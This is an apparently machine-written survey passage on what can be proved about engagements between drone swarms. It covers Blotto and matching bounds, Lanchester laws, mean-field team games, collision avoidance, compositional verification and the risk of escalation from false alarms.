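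Guan and colleagues also tested the strategy on real robots. On a map with seven locations, five of which needed guarding, the critical ratio was four. Eight defenders held off two attackers, but with one defender removed, the attackers broke through within three steps.

*Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information* (2022) studies the defence of a path when attackers become visible only near it. The defenders must be close enough to reach any point on the path no later than an attacker that has just come into view. Stationing defenders away from the path doesn't improve the guarantee.

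### When duels interfere with each other

These methods work because each defender's contribution remains valid whatever happens elsewhere. In combat, this often isn't true.

Attackers may be able to shoot back. In the example with three defenders and four attackers, suppose A4, which no defender is chasing, shoots down D1. A3 then gets through as well. In general, if the maximum matching has r lines and the attackers can destroy at most ℓ defenders, at least r − ℓ attackers still fail to arrive, since each loss removes at most one line. But this requires a reliable limit on defender losses. If every attacker can destroy a defender before the defender reaches it, the matching guarantees nothing.

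In the Blotto game, a defence at exactly the critical ratio has no spare units, so losing one can allow a breach. Shishika and colleagues list games with changing force sizes as future work. *HGFormer* (2025) studies a version in which, each round, both sides move their remaining forces and then fight over each location. It uses reinforcement learning, which may find good strategies but doesn't prove that they work against every opponent.

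Head counts also leave out skill. Under the Blotto rule, defenders need only match the attackers' numbers to hold a location, but in the simulated battle described earlier, the defenders lost to an equal number of attackers that steered better.

If the defenders have a weapon that hits several units at once, the matching bound remains valid but may be far too pessimistic, because the cannon that could destroy any number of robots at a waypoint would count as a single defender with a single capture. If the attackers have such a weapon, ℓ can rise sharply with each shot. The Blotto defence is particularly vulnerable, because against 50 attackers gathered in one place it needs at least 50 defenders at each location they could reach next, and a single blast could destroy all the defenders at one of those locations.

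Decoys make a guaranteed number of captures much less useful, even though the number is still correct. Suppose four real attackers arrive with eight decoys, and each of six defenders can stop any one of the twelve. The matching correctly guarantees six captures. But if the defenders can't tell which attackers are real, they may capture six decoys and let all four real attackers through. With better sensors, the same defenders could stop all four. In a Blotto game that requires four defenders per attacker, adding 50 decoys to 50 attackers raises the number of defenders needed from 200 to 400.

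Defenders can also get in each other's way. The duel calculations assume that each defender has the airspace to itself, but two defenders may have to cross paths to reach their assigned attackers. If a defender would have won its duel by half a second but spends a full second avoiding another defender, its attacker gets through. Designers can allow for this by calculating the duels with a lower maximum speed for the defenders, which leaves some time in reserve. They then have to prove that avoiding collisions never takes longer than this reserve, and the proof has to cover all the defenders together.

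## Treating each force as a density

Matchings and head counts give worst-case guarantees only if separate fights do not interfere. An older approach lets every unit affect every other, but instead of following individual units it tracks the number left in each force, or the fraction in each local state. Calculating how these quantities change takes no longer for fifty thousand drones than for fifty.

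### Lanchester's square law

The simplest model of this kind uses one number per force. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published it during the First World War, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives its main result in a few lines. Suppose R red units fight G green ones. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones:

dR/dt = −gG, dG/dt = −rR.

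Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time, and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant. If this quantity is positive at the start, red wins, because R can never reach zero. A force's strength is therefore proportional to the effectiveness of its units and to the square of their number. In MacKay's example, each green unit is three times as effective as a red one, but red wins with twice as many units because 2² is greater than 3.

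If the units are equally effective, 100 units fighting 80 win with √(100² − 80²) = 60 survivors. If the 80 arrive as two groups of 40, one after the other, the 100 keep √(100² − 40² − 40²), or about 82. The smaller force can also win by fighting the larger one in parts. If the 100 arrive as two successive groups of 50, the 80 destroy both groups and keep about 37 units.

The outcome also depends on whether fire is aimed. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives separate equations for unaimed fire, in which losses are proportional to the product RG because shots into an area hit more often when it contains more targets. The constant quantity is then rR − gG. With equal units, 100 against 80 leaves 20 survivors, whether or not the 80 arrive together. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) interprets this linear law as a series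 of one-on-one duels and the square law as combat in which both sides can aim or concentrate their fire.

According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the starting numbers determine the whole course of the battle if effectiveness stays constant and no reinforcements arrive. But the opponent's tactics affect which units fight each other and how effective their fire is, and the equations take both as given.

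The equations also leave out chance. Under the square law, two units always beat one of the same kind. But if hits occur at random at the same rates, the single unit scores the first hit one time in three and wins the remaining duel half the time, so it wins one fight in six. When 200 units fight 100, the smaller force almost never wins.

### The mean-field limit

This averaging effect allows a more detailed model that replaces the single number with the fraction of a force in each local state, such as 60 percent far, 30 percent near and 10 percent down. The mean-field limit is the behaviour of these fractions as the number of units goes to infinity. If each far unit moves to near with probability 0.2 in each step, exactly 20 percent of the far units in an infinite force do so, and the randomness disappears. This model keeps proportions, unlike the counter abstraction that records only "none"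 or "some".

The amount of computation still depends on the number of local states. With ten local states and fractions rounded to the nearest tenth, two forces have about 8.5 billion joint distributions, equal to the number of joint states for ten drones against ten after merging. Rounding to the nearest percent gives about 1.8 × 10^25. These counts are the same for a hundred drones as for a million, but a realistic template with thousands of local states would make any such grid too large to verify.

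For a finite force of N units, the usual error is of order 1/√N. Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras (2023), in *Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams*, prove a version for units that move independently, even if each has its own probabilities. With k local states, the average distance between the actual and the predicted distribution is at most ½√(k/N). The distance is the share of units that would have to change state to make the two distributions equal. For ten local states, the bound gives:

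| Units in the force | Average share out of place, at most | Average number out of place, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 1,581 |

As the force grows, the share of drones that may be misplaced shrinks, but the bound on their number increases. Treating the force as a density therefore works for predicting roughly where a swarm will be, but it is a poor basis for proving that no attacker ever arrives, because a single misplaced drone can make that claim false.

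The bound also requires independence, because the error does not shrink as N grows if a force acts together. Suppose 100 attackers each choose one of two gates by tossing a coin, and 60 defenders wait at each gate, each able to stop one attacker. If every attacker tosses its own coin, the defenders stop all the attackers about 96 percent of the time. If all the attackers follow a single toss, all 100 go to the same gate and 40 get through every time. Each attacker still chooses each gate half the time, so observing one attacker would not reveal the difference.

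Correlations can also arise by accident, since one jammer, gust of wind or software fault may disable many drones at once. The units must be exchangeable as well, meaning that only the number in each state matters. If one attacker in a thousand carries the warhead, the average behaviour of the other 999 is a poor measure of the danger.

### A game between two coordinators

Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras address part of this problem by letting the opponent choose its strategy. In their game, a Blue team plays a Red team for a fixed number of steps, and each unit has finitely many local states and actions. Every unit sees its own state and the distributions of both teams. Its chance of moving to another state depends on that information, its action and the ratio of the team sizes. Blue tries to maximise a reward that depends only on the two distributions, and Red tries to minimise it.

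In one example, two Blue units try to move from node 1 to node 2, while one Red unit stands at each node. Blue's numerical advantage at node 1 gives each of its units a 62.5 percent chance of moving. Both move with probability 0.39, only one moves with probability 0.47, and neither moves with probability 0.14. In an infinite team facing the same proportions, exactly 62.5 percent would move.

The method solves the infinite version of the game, assuming for now that all units on a team follow the same rule. Each team has a hypothetical coordinator. The Blue coordinator looks at both distributions and issues one instruction to every Blue unit, such as "if you are near, advance with probability 0.7 and otherwise hold". The Red coordinator does the same for Red. The contest between two large forces thus becomes a two-player game whose position is a pair of distributions.

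The calculation works backwards from the last step, where the reward for each pair of distributions is known. For each instruction Blue could give one step earlier, it finds the reply that is worst for Blue, then selects the instruction whose worst reply is least bad. It repeats this until it reaches the start. The units need no coordinator during the engagement, because each can store the resulting strategy and look up its own instruction, provided it knows both distributions.

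Who commits first matters, as it does for the defender who must choose between two gates. Guan and colleagues give an example in which Blue can secure about 0.530 if it must commit first and 0.538 if Red does. Their guarantee uses the lower value, which Blue can achieve even if Red knows Blue's strategy.

They then prove that the strategy also works for finite teams. Let V be the best worst-case expected reward that any Blue strategy could achieve, including strategies that give different units different roles. Against every Red strategy in the model, the coordinator's strategy achieves an expected reward of at least

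V − C/√N,

where N is the size of the smaller team and C does not depend on N. Such a strategy is called ε-optimal, with ε = C/√N.

Red units may follow different rules, although the calculation assumes they all follow the same one. To handle this, the proof replaces Red's actual strategy with an average. If three of four Red units in the same state advance and one holds, the averaged rule has every unit in that state advance with probability 3/4. In a large team, the two strategies lead to almost the same distribution. The backward calculation already accounts for the averaged rule, because the Red coordinator could have issued it.

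A shared coin toss doesn't help Red here either. Its expected result is an average over several team strategies, and the theorem already covers the worst of them. But the theorem assumes that, once the units have chosen their actions, chance affects each one independently, so it doesn't cover a gust that blows a whole formation off course.

### How close this comes to an engagement guarantee

Like the engagement claim, the theorem concerns one strategy for one's own side against every strategy of the other. For a given ratio of team sizes, such as two Blue units for every Red unit, a single calculation covers forces of any size, with an error that shrinks as they grow. However, the theorem guarantees only an expected reward.

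Suppose Blue can keep the expected share of attackers reaching its base to at most 1 percent, whatever Red does. The chance that more than 10 percent reach it is then less than one in ten, because otherwise the expected share would exceed 1 percent. This is a worst-case guarantee within the model, and it would be useful for a base that can survive a few hits.

The claim that no attacker arrives is much harder to support. With 100 attackers, an expected share of 1 percent means one arrival on average. If each attacker gets through independently with probability 0.01, at least one arrives 63 percent of the time. If instead all 100 arrive together with probability 0.01 and none arrive otherwise, at least one arrives only 1 percent of the time. The expected reward is the same in both cases.

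Increasing the size of the forces doesn't help. With N attackers, an error of C/√N in the share that arrive is an error of C√N attackers. The theorem also requires the reward to change gradually with the distributions, but "no attacker arrives" becomes false as soon as the share rises from zero to 1/N. When the reward jumps, the infinite-team limit can be badly wrong. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a team earns one point if exactly 1/√3 of its units are in a certain state. An infinite team can always earn the point, but no finite team can, because 1/√3 is irrational.

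The constant C can be very large, because in the proof the factor that multiplies each step's error at least doubles with every further step that remains. For a ten-step game with two local states per unit, where the reward is the share of Blue units in one of those states, the proof's formulas guarantee an error below 0.1 only if each team has roughly a billion units. The true error may be far smaller, since the formulas allow for the worst accumulation at every step. A planner would still need a much tighter bound for a defence of 50 drones.

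Small teams can also lose a lot by giving every unit the same rule. In another example, Blue has three units and wants to keep a share of 1/√2, about 71 percent, at a node. If each unit stays with that probability, the Red units trying to cross succeed with an average probability of 0.518. If two Blue units are told to stay and the third to leave, the probability falls to 0.016. Guan and colleagues computed the loss for increasing team sizes and found that it shrank at the predicted rate.

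Some special cases have smaller errors. *Independent RL for Cooperative-Competitive Agents* (2024) studies teams whose motion follows linear equations and whose costs are quadratic. It proves that the infinite-team solution is an equilibrium up to an error of order 1/M, where M is a lower bound on the size of each team. Ignoring constants, the error is 1 percent for M = 100, compared with 10 percent for 1/√M. But this result limits how much a team can gain by changing its own strategy, not how much damage an enemy can do.

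### Learning the strategies

Grids of distributions soon become too large, so *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) trains neural networks instead. All the units on a team share one network, which takes a unit's own state and the two distributions as input. The size of the network therefore doesn't depend on the number of units.

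In their battlefield game, 100 Blue units try to reach target cells on a grid while 100 Red units try to stop them. A unit's chance of being put out of action in a cell grows with the enemy's numerical advantage there. On an 8-by-8 grid, Blue learned to feint towards one target and switch to another. In another run, part of the Red team left one target to reinforce the other and eliminated an entire Blue group.

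Jeloka and colleagues prove that restricting a team to one shared rule reduces its performance by at most order 1/√N, even against opponents with different rules. The theorem applies to the exact solution of the restricted game, which training is not guaranteed to find. In a simple test game with a known value of −1/3, training came close, with an average reward of −0.331. In the battlefield game, the researchers tested the Blue network against five trained Red teams. Its average score was between 76 and 86, higher than that of any other Blue team against the same opponents, though a Red team outside those five might still find a weakness.

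Units also don't need to see the enemy's whole distribution. They can instead count the enemies nearby and exchange estimates with their neighbours over several rounds. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the total reward changes by at most Kε plus a term of order 1/√N, for some constant K. This bound compares games in which both teams follow their learned strategies, so it doesn't cover an enemy that deliberately hides part of its force to exploit the estimates.

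### What studies of swarm engagements have shown

Most research on swarm engagements is about which tactics work well against a particular kind of opponent. The results are useful for design, but the models usually take the opponent's behaviour as an input.

In the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *UAV Swarm Tactics*, Gaertner (2013) simulated battles between two swarms of 50 drones, each protecting a valuable target. Each drone followed a small set of rules. Gaertner varied factors including the starting positions, the number of drones that could go after the same enemy, and the balance between attack and defence, which had the greatest influence on the outcome. The analysis also suggested that a smaller swarm could destroy the enemy's valuable target by concentrating its forces and accepting heavy losses.

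The thesis also contains a two-level Markov model, in which the system moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The lower level models a fight between two drones, and its results supply probabilities for the upper level, which models the larger battle. Aggressive swarms did better in both this model and the simulation. This agreement is some evidence against a programming error, but it proves nothing about other tactics. An enemy that changes its behaviour in response to the defence would change the probabilities.

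In *A Probabilistic Guidance Approach to Swarm-to-Swarm Engagement Problem*, Uzun and Üre (2020) prove a bound on the outcome. They divide the map into cells. Each attacker moves between cells with given probabilities that eventually lead it to the base. When opposing drones meet in a cell, they eliminate each other one for one. The defenders choose a line of cells across the attackers' route, calculate what share of the attackers will enter each cell, and spread out in the same proportions.

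Uzun and Üre prove that, under some further assumptions, this limits the expected number of attackers that reach the base. Their algorithm then moves the line as far from the base as it can while keeping that number below a chosen limit. They tried the method in several simulated engagements.

The proof assumes that the defenders know the attackers' current distribution and all their movement probabilities. Suppose 100 defenders expect 70 attackers in the north and 30 in the south, and split up to match. If all 100 attackers go north instead, 30 get through, and if they all go south, 70 do. The theorem therefore covers one opposing strategy, whereas the coordinator theorem covers every strategy in its model.

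*A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation in Swarm to Swarm Engagement Problems* (Demir and Ure, 2022) removes the need to know the enemy's strategy in advance by training a program through trial and error in simulation. The program summarises each swarm as three clusters, recording the centre and spread of each, so 36 numbers describe both swarms whatever their size. At each decision, it divides its own drones into up to five groups and gives each group an average command and a degree of variation. Each drone then draws its command at random from its group's range.

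In simulations, 100 defenders eliminated 50 attackers, and 50 defenders eliminated 50 attackers that came in two waves. When the program was also rewarded for outnumbering the enemy locally, its drones stayed together against the first wave, roughly as Lanchester's square law implies they should. Demir and Ure offer these runs as evidence that the method adapts to different situations, but they prove no bound. Although the program doesn't receive the enemy's rules, it learns only from the enemies it meets in training. The program could also miss a lone attacker, because one drone would barely change the summary of a large cluster's centre and spread.

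Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, found that replacing individual drones with averages in a model can cause a serious error. They used optimal control, which searches for the paths that give the best result under known equations of motion. In their model, defenders try to save a valuable unit while attackers fly towards it. Nearby defenders repel the attackers, so the defence can herd them away as well as shoot them.

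A realistic simulation removes drones at random as they are shot down, which makes the paths difficult to optimise. A simpler model keeps every drone in the equations and calculates its probability of having survived. In this model, a defender that had almost certainly been destroyed still repelled attackers at full strength. The optimised paths relied on these dead defenders to steer the swarm away, an effect Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding".

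One correction reduces a drone's influence in proportion to its survival probability, and another removes its influence once that probability falls to 50 percent. In a test with 200 defenders against 2,066 attackers and identical weapons, both corrected models came close to the average of 200 random simulations, while the uncorrected model greatly overestimated the valuable unit's chance of survival.

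The error also affects how many defenders a planner would request. These are the numbers that each model considers sufficient against 50 attackers:

| Influence of drones that have probably been destroyed | Attackers have 10% more range | Defenders have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at full strength | 21 | 21 |
| Falls with survival probability | 52 | 37 |
| Ends at 50% survival probability | 65 | 30 |

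The uncorrected model gives 21 defenders in both cases, even though the range advantage has changed sides. The corrected models' estimates change sensibly but differ from each other by 7 to 13 defenders, and neither model's estimate is always the more conservative. Walton and colleagues therefore checked four cases against random simulations. Both corrected models correctly predicted whether the valuable unit would survive, while the uncorrected model predicted survival every time, including in the two cases where the unit was destroyed.

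These comparisons are numerical, and no theorem bounds the error. Walton and colleagues also state that their results require the attackers' coordination strategy and weapons to be known or estimated. The herding works only because the attackers avoid defenders. An enemy could remove that behavior with a software update, and any defenders still flying would then have to shoot down attackers they were meant to steer away.

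## What guarantees about single units imply for the whole engagement

Density models describe whole forces, but their guarantees are mostly about averages. Designers can also prove a strict property of each drone and then work out what it implies for the force and the engagement.

### The argument that only local guarantees are possible

Some people conclude that worst-case guarantees can cover only local behaviour, meaning what one unit does by itself or towards one other aircraft. The argument has three premises:

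1. A joint model of two large forces has too many states to check.
2. The opponent keeps its design secret, so nobody could write down the joint model anyway.
3. Designers can check the properties of units one unit at a time.

A program can't search every state when there are too many, but a proof can avoid the search. The invariant for the model with perfect shots covers a million defenders against a million attackers, and a matching covers 50 against 50 when the duels don't interfere with each other. Most real engagements arguably lack such structure, so verifying them is hard because of how the units interact as well as how many there are.

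A permissive model that allows everything the enemy's drones could physically do is still possible when secrecy rules out an exact one. Even a local guarantee, such as "this drone never collides with an intruder", requires limits on how the intruder can fly. If secrecy ruled out every guarantee about an engagement, it would rule out this one too.

Checking units one at a time is enough to verify a property that depends only on each unit's own program and inputs, such as "never fires without authorisation". It isn't enough to rule out collisions, because a drone that avoids one neighbour may fly into another.

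Guarantees about single units don't establish guarantees about the whole engagement, though they help explain why designers start with local properties. Collision avoidance illustrates how much local guarantees can establish.

### Collision avoidance in proofs and in the air

ACAS X is an airborne system that tells pilots how to avoid colliding with another aircraft. Earlier analyses assumed that the intruder hardly manoeuvres. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder may change course. They proved that, under stated conditions, the pilot's aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. This worst-case guarantee holds against an opponent that reacts, but it covers only two aircraft.

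In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley tested a different method on eight real quadrotors. Every half second, each drone's on-board computer calculates a box meant to contain every position the drone could reach in the next four seconds. The calculation starts from the drone's measured position and velocity, with error margins of 1.5 metres and 1.5 metres per second. It first treats the four seconds as a single step, which gives a large box. It then keeps halving the step and recalculating until about 5 milliseconds have passed. Shorter steps give a tighter box and so fewer false alarms.

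The drone broadcasts its box, and each drone that receives it compares it with its own. If the two boxes don't overlap, the pair is safe until the received box expires. If they overlap, the drone brakes and hovers.

The tests consisted of 140 outdoor flights, six of them with all eight drones. The researchers set up collisions by ordering the drones to the same point at the same height. The software detected all 140 collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened.

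Communication limited the method more than computation did. A full check took about 500 to 520 milliseconds, of which broadcasting took 300 to 500. In the second round of flights, the slowest broadcast took nearly 2.8 of the four seconds that the box covers. Phillips and colleagues estimated from the first round's computing times that the on-board computers could handle 3,968 drones. Comparing boxes took longer in the second round, and the same formula gives only about 630 drones with those times. The team expects the radio network to overload well before the computers do.

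About 40 percent of the messages never arrived. If a drone sends five in a row, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99 percent. This is a probability rather than a worst-case guarantee, and it assumes independent losses, whereas a jammer that blocks one message can also block the next four.

An enemy wouldn't broadcast its box, so the defender would have to allow for every possible manoeuvre. An intruder that can turn instantly and flies at 10 metres per second, the top speed of the test drones, might be 40 metres away in any direction after four seconds. Seen from above, its box would cover 6,400 square metres. The whole test mission covered 7,800, so nearly every defender in the area would have to brake.

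Outdoor tests of this kind are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers that proposed new methods for swarm control, verification or task management. Only 8 percent included outdoor experiments, and only 1 percent involved flying more than three aircraft. Most of the methods have therefore had little exposure to wind, GPS errors and lost messages.

### Why avoiding one neighbour is not enough

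Pairwise guarantees may not keep even three aircraft safe. In *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016) start with vehicles that can each avoid one other vehicle, whatever it does, if they react in time. With three vehicles, avoiding one can still lead to an unavoidable conflict with the third.

One solution is to coordinate the three vehicles so that vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, vehicle 2 avoids vehicle 3, and vehicle 3 avoids vehicle 1. Each pair then has one vehicle responsible for avoiding the other, so no two ever collide, provided each vehicle can still avoid its assigned neighbour at the start.

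Four vehicles can take responsibility for only four of their six pairs, and 50 vehicles for only 50 of their 1,225. The method therefore gives no hard guarantee for more than three vehicles, although in simulations of larger groups it did much better than having each vehicle avoid its most dangerous neighbour. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) gives more general coordination conditions and a simpler proof, but the guarantee still covers only three vehicles.

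### Assume-guarantee reasoning

To combine guarantees about units, designers have to write down what each unit relies on. Assume-guarantee reasoning uses statements of the form ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines this to mean that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies assumption A, the system also satisfies property P. The simplest rule for two components is:

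If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here M₁ ∥ M₂ is the system of both components running together, and "true" means no assumption. Suppose M₁ is a defender that needs one round to reload, and M₂ is a gate that lets in at most one attacker every two rounds. The designers check that the defender stops every attacker if attackers arrive at least two rounds apart (assumption A), and check separately that the gate ensures this spacing. They don't need to model the defender and the gate together.

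*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that this rule is sound and complete for programs that communicate with each other. Completeness is easy to achieve because, if the joint system is correct, M₂ itself can serve as the assumption. But the check is then as large as before, so the rule saves work only if someone finds an assumption much simpler than M₂. If M₂ is the enemy, its design is secret and nobody can check it against the assumption, so the assumption has to rest on physical limits.

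A contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard definition of how contracts combine. As long as the combined assumption holds, the whole system guarantees exactly what follows from all its components' guarantees taken together. A swarm of a thousand verified drones therefore gains no further guarantee from its size.

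Units in a swarm often rely on each other, which makes the reasoning circular. Suppose each of two forces promises not to fire in any round where the other side doesn't fire. These promises don't ensure peace. If both sides fire in the same round, neither has broken its promise, because neither side's assumption was true.

Suppose instead that each side promises not to fire unless the other side fired in an earlier round. Round 1 has no earlier round, so neither side fires. Neither side can then fire in round 2, or in any later round. Because each promise depends only on earlier rounds, the argument is no longer circular and becomes a proof by induction over time. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces the use of such induction to Misra and Chandy in 1981.

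In general, circular reasoning about safety properties is sound if each component keeps its guarantee for one step longer than its assumption holds. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) proves a similar result for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. Ordinary contracts are enough for components in a chain, but components in a feedback loop generally need stronger ones.

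### Two defenders and one intruder

Muniraj, Abou Jaoude and Farhood (2020), in *On Using Composability Tools for Reliability Analysis of Unmanned Multi-Aircraft Systems*, applied this reasoning to two fixed-wing drones that have to disable a third. For six seconds, at least one defender must stay within 35 metres of the intruder, and all three aircraft must stay at least 4 metres apart. The intruder starts with one defender above it and one below. It can fly at 10 to 20 metres per second and has a minimum turning radius of 80 metres. The defenders can reach 25 metres per second.

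Each defender follows a moving reference point. The researchers proved that one of the two points is always about 20 metres from the intruder, that the other is never closer than 19.65 metres, and that the points stay 32 metres apart. If each defender also stays within 14 metres of its own point, simple arithmetic does the rest:

| Requirement | What the parts guarantee |
|---|---|
| One defender at most 35 m from the intruder | 20.35 + 14 = 34.35 m |
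| Both defenders at least 4 m from the intruder | 19.65 − 14 = 5.65 m |
| Defenders at least 4 m from each other | 32 − 14 − 14 = 4 m |

The last line leaves no margin, and the 14 metres are the one part the researchers couldn't prove. They simulated 100 intruder paths, 1,000 times each with varying wind and sensor noise, and the error always stayed below 14 metres. They state that this isn't a proof. An intruder that chooses its path to mislead the defenders might cause a larger error than any of those 100 paths did.

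Even so, the decomposition helps designers locate faults. If the real system fails while the intruder stays within the assumed limits, they know that the fault lies in the 14-metre bound. The decomposition also reduced the work of testing, because the simulations only had to follow one defender and its reference point.

### Goals that a team can reach but its members cannot

These rules take each unit's behaviour as given, but a guarantee may instead be about what a team can enforce if it chooses well. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022) builds on the fact that a strategy works in the real environment if it works in a less restricted one.

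Mikulski and colleagues (2023) developed this into a rule for whole teams. For each member, the analyst writes a simplified model that allows at least everything its real neighbours might do, then looks for a strategy that achieves that member's own goal in the model. If every member has such a strategy, the team can achieve all the goals together. When members remember everything they have seen, searching for a joint strategy is undecidable, but the individual searches are still decidable.

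The rule is sound but can miss joint strategies. In one example, two trains share a tunnel, and each has to pass through again and again. Both can do so by taking turns, but neither can guarantee its own passage, because the light might stay green for the other train forever. Likewise, two defenders can use a pincer to stop an intruder that neither could stop alone.

A second rule lets members plan jointly within subgroups. It is complete, but only because the whole team can count as one subgroup, in which case the rule saves no work.

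In tests with three delivery robots in a small factory, the full model had 550,000 states and the search for a strategy timed out. Splitting the problem reduced this to 27,000 states, and the search took less than a hundredth of a second. But with four robots, even the split search timed out. In another task, where the robots worked in pairs, the method handled six robots but not eight.

### Twenty shots at one target

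Suppose a proof shows that no unit ever fires twice at the same target. Twenty units can all keep this guarantee and still fire twenty shots at one attacker, and the other attackers can advance while the units reload.

Unit limits can prevent this kind of waste only if the designers can divide the budget in advance. To limit the force to 40 shots, they can give each of the 20 units two shots, and no unit needs to know what the others do. They can't enforce "at most two shots at any target" this way, because two shots can't be divided among 20 units. They could make two units responsible for each sector, but if all the attackers come through one sector, the other 18 defenders can't help.

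A shared count of the shots at each target is more flexible. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) shows that designers can prove an inductive invariant one component at a time, provided that only one component acts at any moment. But if two drones read a count of one at the same moment, both may fire, and the target receives three shots. The proof therefore has to cover how the drones update the count, including when the enemy jams the radio.

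Success rates for small teams don't give an exact success rate for a larger force either. In *Building Large-Scale Drone Defenses from Small-Team Strategies*, Douglas, Franklin and colleagues (2026) optimised teams of up to eight defenders against up to five attackers, then combined them into larger forces. Their program chooses a combination by multiplying the teams' success rates. For example, if a defence against eight attackers splits into two battles, and the defenders have a 90 percent chance of winning each, the program predicts an 81 percent chance of winning both. This assumes that the battles don't affect each other, which is only approximately true.

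Some teams that were strong alone did badly when combined with others, and some tactics worked only in small battles. With 26 defenders against 20 attackers, the best tenth of the combined forces won 22 percent of the time on average. Correcting the small teams' ratings with results from full-size battles raised the figure to 45 percent. Mixing individual drones' tactics instead of keeping whole teams together produced very poor results. The attackers flew randomised wavy paths, so these are averages against one kind of enemy.

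### One false alarm

Suppose two forces of 1,000 drones face each other, and each drone fires only if its sensors report a shot from the other side. With perfect sensors, the proof by induction applies and no drone ever fires.

Suppose, hypothetically, that each drone has a false alarm with probability 1 in 10,000 per hour. A single drone would then run for almost 14 months, on average, before its first false alarm. The probability that at least one of the 2,000 drones has one within an hour is

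1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2000 ≈ 0.18,

or about 18 percent. Within a day it is over 99 percent. The drone with the false alarm fires a real shot, the other side correctly reports it, and the battle begins. Each drone has followed its rule throughout. To reduce the risk to 1 percent per hour, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 200,000 per drone.

Requiring confirmation reduces the risk much more, at least in theory. If a drone may fire only when two drones in its force report a shot within the same second, the hourly risk falls to about 1 in 360,000. But this holds only if false alarms are independent, and a flash of lightning could trigger many at once. A drone under real attack would also have to wait for another drone to confirm the attack before firing.

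How far the fighting spreads depends on both sides' rules. Suppose Blue returns *a* shots on average for each shot it receives, and Red returns *b*. After one mistaken shot by Blue, Red fires *b* shots, Blue fires *ab*, and so on. The exchange dies out if *ab* is less than 1 and grows if it is greater. If Blue returns one shot for every two it receives, *a* is 0.5. With *b* = 1.5, the two sides fire about ten shots in total. With *b* = 3, each side fires 50 percent more shots each time it responds, until one side runs out of drones or ammunition. Blue follows the same rule in both cases, so no test of Blue's force alone could show which will happen.

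### Which properties carry over

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, point out that existing international robot safety standards cover individual robots but not the swarm as a whole. Their example is a swarm that runs a public cloakroom. One requirement is that a robot near a visitor moves at less than 0.25 metres per second, which designers can check robot by robot. Another is that the whole swarm comes within 2 metres of a person fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds. A robot can't detect that it is about to break this limit without information about what the others have done.

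Properties of an engagement differ in the same way:

| Property | What a proof has to cover |
|---|---|
| No unit fires without authorisation | each unit |
| The force fires at most 40 shots in total | each unit, with a fixed allowance |
| No target receives more than two shots | the units' coordination |
| No two friendly units collide | the units' coordination and message delays |
| No attacker arrives | the defence, plus limits on the attackers' numbers and abilities |
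| Our side wins | both forces |
| A false alarm does not start a battle | both forces |

A property holds for the whole force if it is the same requirement for every unit and each unit can meet it whatever the others do. The number of units then doesn't matter, provided that the proof covers every type of unit and software version in the force.

Other properties, including most useful defence guarantees, need a shared budget, a coordination rule or an assumption about the enemy. These guarantees can be strict, but designers have to state the assumption with them, because they no longer hold if the enemy brings more or faster drones than assumed.

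Whether a force wins or avoids escalation depends on both sides. Suppose two identical forces start from equivalent positions, and one has a strategy that guarantees a win against every opponent. The other could use the same strategy, and then both would have to win, which is impossible. So neither side has such a strategy, however thoroughly it has verified its own drones. A guaranteed win requires some advantage over the other side, such as more drones or better weapons.

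No force can guarantee peace against every opponent either, because the opponent may simply attack. One can prove that a particular pair of rules doesn't turn a false alarm into a battle, but this requires knowing both rules. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unanticipated escalation among the risks of AI-powered weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that autonomous weapons are likely to make crises less stable, according to a summary by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

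*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum for states to share information about their deployments of military systems that use machine learning. If states also used it to agree on limits to return fire, they could check those limits together for escalation. Each side would still need a way to verify that the other's drones follow the rules it disclosed.
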